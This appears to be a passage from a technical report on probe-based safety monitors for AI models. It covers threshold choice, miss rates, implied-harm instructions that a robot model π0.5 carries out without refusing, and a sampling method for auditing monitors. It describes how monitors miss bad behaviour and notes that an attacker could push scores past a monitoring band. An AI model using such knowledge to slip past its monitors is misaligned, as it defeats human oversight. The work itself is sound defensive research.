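The monitor that missed all 38 bad cases in that test at its 5% threshold also raised no false alarms on 75 harmless cases, so the threshold was above every score in the test set. The monitor failed because its threshold was set too high. The test doesn't show whether the behaviour becomes rarer at very high scores, because no test case scored that high.

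A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per moment or per episode. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a probe to recognize the moments before a robot arm fails at a task. Within failed episodes, the probe separated those moments from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from episodes with unaltered camera images, but the probe still produced an average of 3.32 separate warnings in each of those episodes. A threshold set this way limits how much of the time a warning is active, but an episode has many moments in which a new warning can start.

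Some of those warnings may have been correct, since the robot failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images in the main experiment. The AUROC is probably too high, because the training and test episodes shared tasks and starting positions. It also fell to 0.689 when the researchers shifted the camera image instead of blocking part of it.

### Harm that is only implied

In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested whether monitors recognize when someone requests an ordinary task for a harmful reason. They used kitchen tasks such as turning on a stove, and wrote each harmful reason in three ways. In the implied version, the user might mention that a cat likes to sit on the stove and should learn not to. In the direct version, the user says that the hot surface will burn the cat's paws, and in the blunt version, the user says they want to burn the cat's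 paws.

The robot model π0.5 can output only movements, so it cannot refuse. It completed 95% to 97% of the tasks at each of the three levels of explicitness, about as often as when the reason was harmless. The researchers tested one linear probe on π0.5 and another on the language model Llama 2 7B, which read the same instructions. They trained the probes to separate blunt instructions from harmless ones, then applied them to all three levels.

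| Wording | Llama 2 7B: average score | Llama 2 7B: flagged | π0.5: average score | π0.5: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied | 0.54 | 6% | 0.33 | 12% |
| Direct | 0.83 | 49% | 0.50 | 16% |
| Blunt | 1.00 | 100% | 0.82 | 16% |

Both average scores rise steadily, but the flag rates do not rise in proportion. For Llama 2 7B, the average score nearly doubles from implied to blunt wording, while the flag rate rises from 6% to 100%. When many scores lie just below the threshold, a gradual rise in score causes an abrupt rise in alarms.

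The π0.5 probe ranked blunt instructions above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.97, yet it flagged only 16% of the blunt instructions. Karne and Balaji aimed for a false positive rate of 1%, but they set each threshold using only 40 to 47 harmless instructions. In practice, each threshold was the highest score among them, so one unusual harmless instruction could make the probe miss most harmful ones. By Gao's formula, a threshold set at the top score among 47 independent examples can be certified only to a false positive rate of about 6%. Karne and Balaji describe these flag rates as indicative only.

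Both probes' scores rise as instructions become more explicit, but the robot is as likely to carry out an implied harm as a blunt one, so neither probe shows a reversal. A high threshold therefore selects for blunt wording but not for likelihood of harm. Human annotators recognized harmful intent in 82% of the implied instructions, so the low flag rates are unlikely to reflect only ambiguity.

The probes may have relied partly on vocabulary. A classifier trained on the same kind of instructions, using only which words appeared, flagged 57% of the implied harm. But vocabulary does not explain why robot training weakened the signal, because π0.5 and the vision-language model it was built from received the same text. The AUROC was 0.20 lower in π0.5 for implied harm, but only 0.03 lower for blunt requests.

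### Distinguishing the causes of a miss

Every case a monitor misses has a score below the threshold, so the score alone doesn't explain the miss. To find the cause, an operator needs to know how often the behaviour occurs at different scores. The hypothetical rates below are for a monitor that flags only the top quarter of its score range, and are listed from the lowest quarter to the highest.

| Cause of the misses | Behaviour rates, weakest to strongest | Effect of a lower threshold |
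|---|---|---|
| The signal is weak in many bad transcripts | 1%, 3%, 10%, 40% | Catches more, but a smaller share of alarms is correct |
| The threshold is above the peak of the curve | 1%, 10%, 3%, 0% | Catches more, and a larger share of alarms is correct |
| The direction does not track the behaviour | 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% | Catches more only in proportion to the number of alarms |

Implied instructions produce a weak signal, as do long prompts once the probe has averaged over them. The clearest case of a direction that fails to track its target is the probe for test questions, which had learned to recognize their format. None of the monitors tested here has been shown to have its threshold above a peak.

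Gao's results allow a rough check for whether refusals peak below the top of the score range. A probe read the activations of Llama 3.2 3B before it answered and predicted whether it would refuse, so the labels describe what the model did. The table below covers 762 requests that were not in the training data, split by score at the thresholds for 5% and 10% false alarms. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which should fall towards the top of the range if there is such a peak.

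| Probe score | Share of refusals | Share of non-refusals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 5% threshold | 70.7% | 1.8% | 39 |
| Between the thresholds | 6.0% | 4.6% | 1.3 |
| Below the 10% threshold | 23.4% | 93.6% | 0.25 |

The ratio rises sharply with the score, as a threshold monitor requires. The remaining misses are mostly refusals with weak signals. The ratio could still fall within the top group without the results showing it, because that group contains most of the refusals and Gao does not divide it further.

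This result is reassuring about the probe but less so about monitors built from a concept. Training a probe to predict refusals tends to pick a direction along which refusals become more common. Neither the training nor the labelling of an SAE feature such as "unsafe and risky code" checks whether bad actions become more common as the feature gets stronger, and steering in Claude Mythos Preview showed that they do not always do so.

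### Lowering the threshold and reviewing more alarms

A lower threshold helps both when the signal is weak and when the curve has a peak, but it also flags more harmless inputs. Karne and Balaji measured this trade-off for text guards, which are separate models that screen the instructions. At a threshold that flagged 1.4% of 71 harmless robot instructions, WildGuard missed the harm and the robot completed the task in 58% of the implied-harm runs that π0.5 was asked to perform. At a threshold that flagged 9.9%, this fell to 13%. For Llama Guard 3, the same change reduced it only from 75% to 62%.

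A probe in Gao's test on hijacked agents had a similar trade-off. Moving from the 5% to the 10% threshold increased the cases it caught from 2 to 20 out of 38, but false alarms rose from zero to 14 of the 75 harmless cases, well above the intended limit.

A language model can check the extra alarms more cheaply than people can. Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with a prompted Gemini model. Their system clears requests that score below a lower threshold, raises an alarm for those above an upper one and sends the rest to Gemini. When it sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its weighted error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting also had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

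This arrangement would suit a behaviour that peaks at moderate strengths, because the reviewer sees the middle of the range, but only if the lower threshold is below the peak. Kramár and colleagues designed it for requests on which the probe is uncertain and did not test it on this kind of behaviour.

A monitor could also flag only scores within a band and ignore higher ones, but none of these tests supports doing so, and it would save few reviews, as in the four-bin example. An attacker who knew about the upper limit could add alarming text to a request to push its score above the band.

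### Adding a second signal or a more flexible probe

If refusals cause the fall in bad actions when the danger feature is strong, then among transcripts with a weak refusal feature, bad actions should keep becoming more common as the danger feature gets stronger. A monitor that raised an alarm only when the danger feature was strong and the refusal feature was weak would exclude refused tasks, so it could use a lower danger threshold for the same number of reviews. If later training stopped the model from refusing, the refusal feature might stay weak, and the alarms would then continue. An agent can refuse one step and take another, so the monitor would need to compare the two features at the same point in the transcript.

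The closest evidence comes from combining activations with information other than a refusal feature. In Gao's test on high-stakes requests, the probe caught 50% at the 5% threshold, a text-based classifier caught 38%, and a combination caught 64% with slightly fewer false alarms than the probe. On the 762 new refusal requests, the combination caught 70.7%, the same as the probe alone, and on hijacked agents it caught one case instead of two. A second signal helps when it contains information that the first lacks, and these results do not show whether refusal features contain such information.

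A non-linear probe can give its highest score to activations at intermediate values along a direction, which a linear probe cannot do. More complex probes did much better in Google's tests, but it is hard to attribute the gains to this ability. The attention probe in the third row of the table passes activations through a small neural network, yet it missed 88% of the long-prompt attacks because it averaged over the whole prompt. Training the same kind of probe on long prompts cut that to 1.3% but multiplied the training cost by 22. The linear probe with a moving average missed fewer of these attacks than either of the non-linear probes trained without long prompts, but it raised many more false alarms. Most of the improvement on long prompts therefore came from how the probes combined tokens.

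Researchers can also train the probe on measured behaviour instead of a concept. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, gave Qwen2.5 7B sets of physics questions that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They labelled a set as sensitive if changing the detail sharply reduced the model's confidence in the right answer. A probe predicted sensitivity from activations recorded before the model answered, with an AUROC of 0.760.

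The probe's Brier score, the average squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the outcomes, was 0.204. Always predicting the overall rate would score about 0.25, so the improvement was modest. A classifier that used only the model's uncertainty about its next token scored 0.214 and had an AUROC of 0.727. Its difference from the probe could be due to chance. Training on behaviour gives the monitor the right target, but does not ensure that the activations contain much more information than a signal that takes less compute.

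Developers can also train a monitor for the threshold that its operator plans to use. In an exploratory experiment on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to rank well only in the range from zero to 10% false alarms. Its overall AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but it caught 81.1% of refusals at the 10% threshold instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. A version aimed at the 5% threshold caught 57.4%, compared with 71.9% for the original.

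### A binned test for a monitor's owner

The owner of a monitor can look for a peak by measuring the observed curve. Recording feature strengths takes little compute, so the owner can score every transcript from a period of ordinary use and sort the transcripts into bins by score. The owner can then draw a random sample from each bin and label what the model did. Strong activations are rare, so a simple random sample of all the transcripts would leave the top bins almost empty.

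The people or judge model labeling the transcripts should not see the scores. The labels should also separate bad actions from refusals and ordinary work. If a single label covered any response to danger, its frequency could keep rising with feature strength while bad actions became less frequent, as in the softmax example.

The monitor's owner can also estimate the miss rate from the same sample. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts. The owner labels 500 of the flagged transcripts and finds 50 bad actions, which implies about 100 among all 1,000. A sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts contains 4 bad actions, which implies about 396 among all 99,000. The monitor then misses about 80% of the bad actions, even though they are 25 times as common above the threshold as below it. So a high miss rate alone is not evidence of a peak.

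The estimate is also imprecise. Finding 4 cases in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 1%, so the miss rate could be about 50% to 90%. The owner could narrow this range by dividing the unflagged transcripts into bins by score and labelling more from the bins just below the threshold, where most misses are likely to be.

To show a peak, the owner has to find that the behaviour rate is lower in a stronger bin than in a weaker one, by more than chance would explain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level, the owner needs about 195 labelled transcripts in each bin. A fall from 1% to 0.3% requires about 2,070 in each. For very rare behaviour, the owner may have to measure a more common, related behaviour instead, such as any unauthorized action rather than only destructive ones, and accept that its curve may differ.

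Judge errors matter most in the weakest bins. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless transcripts as bad, a true rate of 0.4% appears as 1.4%, while a true rate of 10% appears as 10.9%. In the previous example, the estimated number of misses would rise from 396 to nearly 1,400. A person should therefore check every positive label from the weak bins.

The owner should repeat the calculation for each main kind of task. If bad actions become rarer at high strengths only when agentic tasks and open requests for harm are binned together, separate thresholds may help. If they also become rarer within agentic tasks, the owner needs a lower threshold or another signal for those tasks. The owner should then test the new rule on fresh transcripts and measure the curve again after further post-training, which can change both a feature's direction and its effect.
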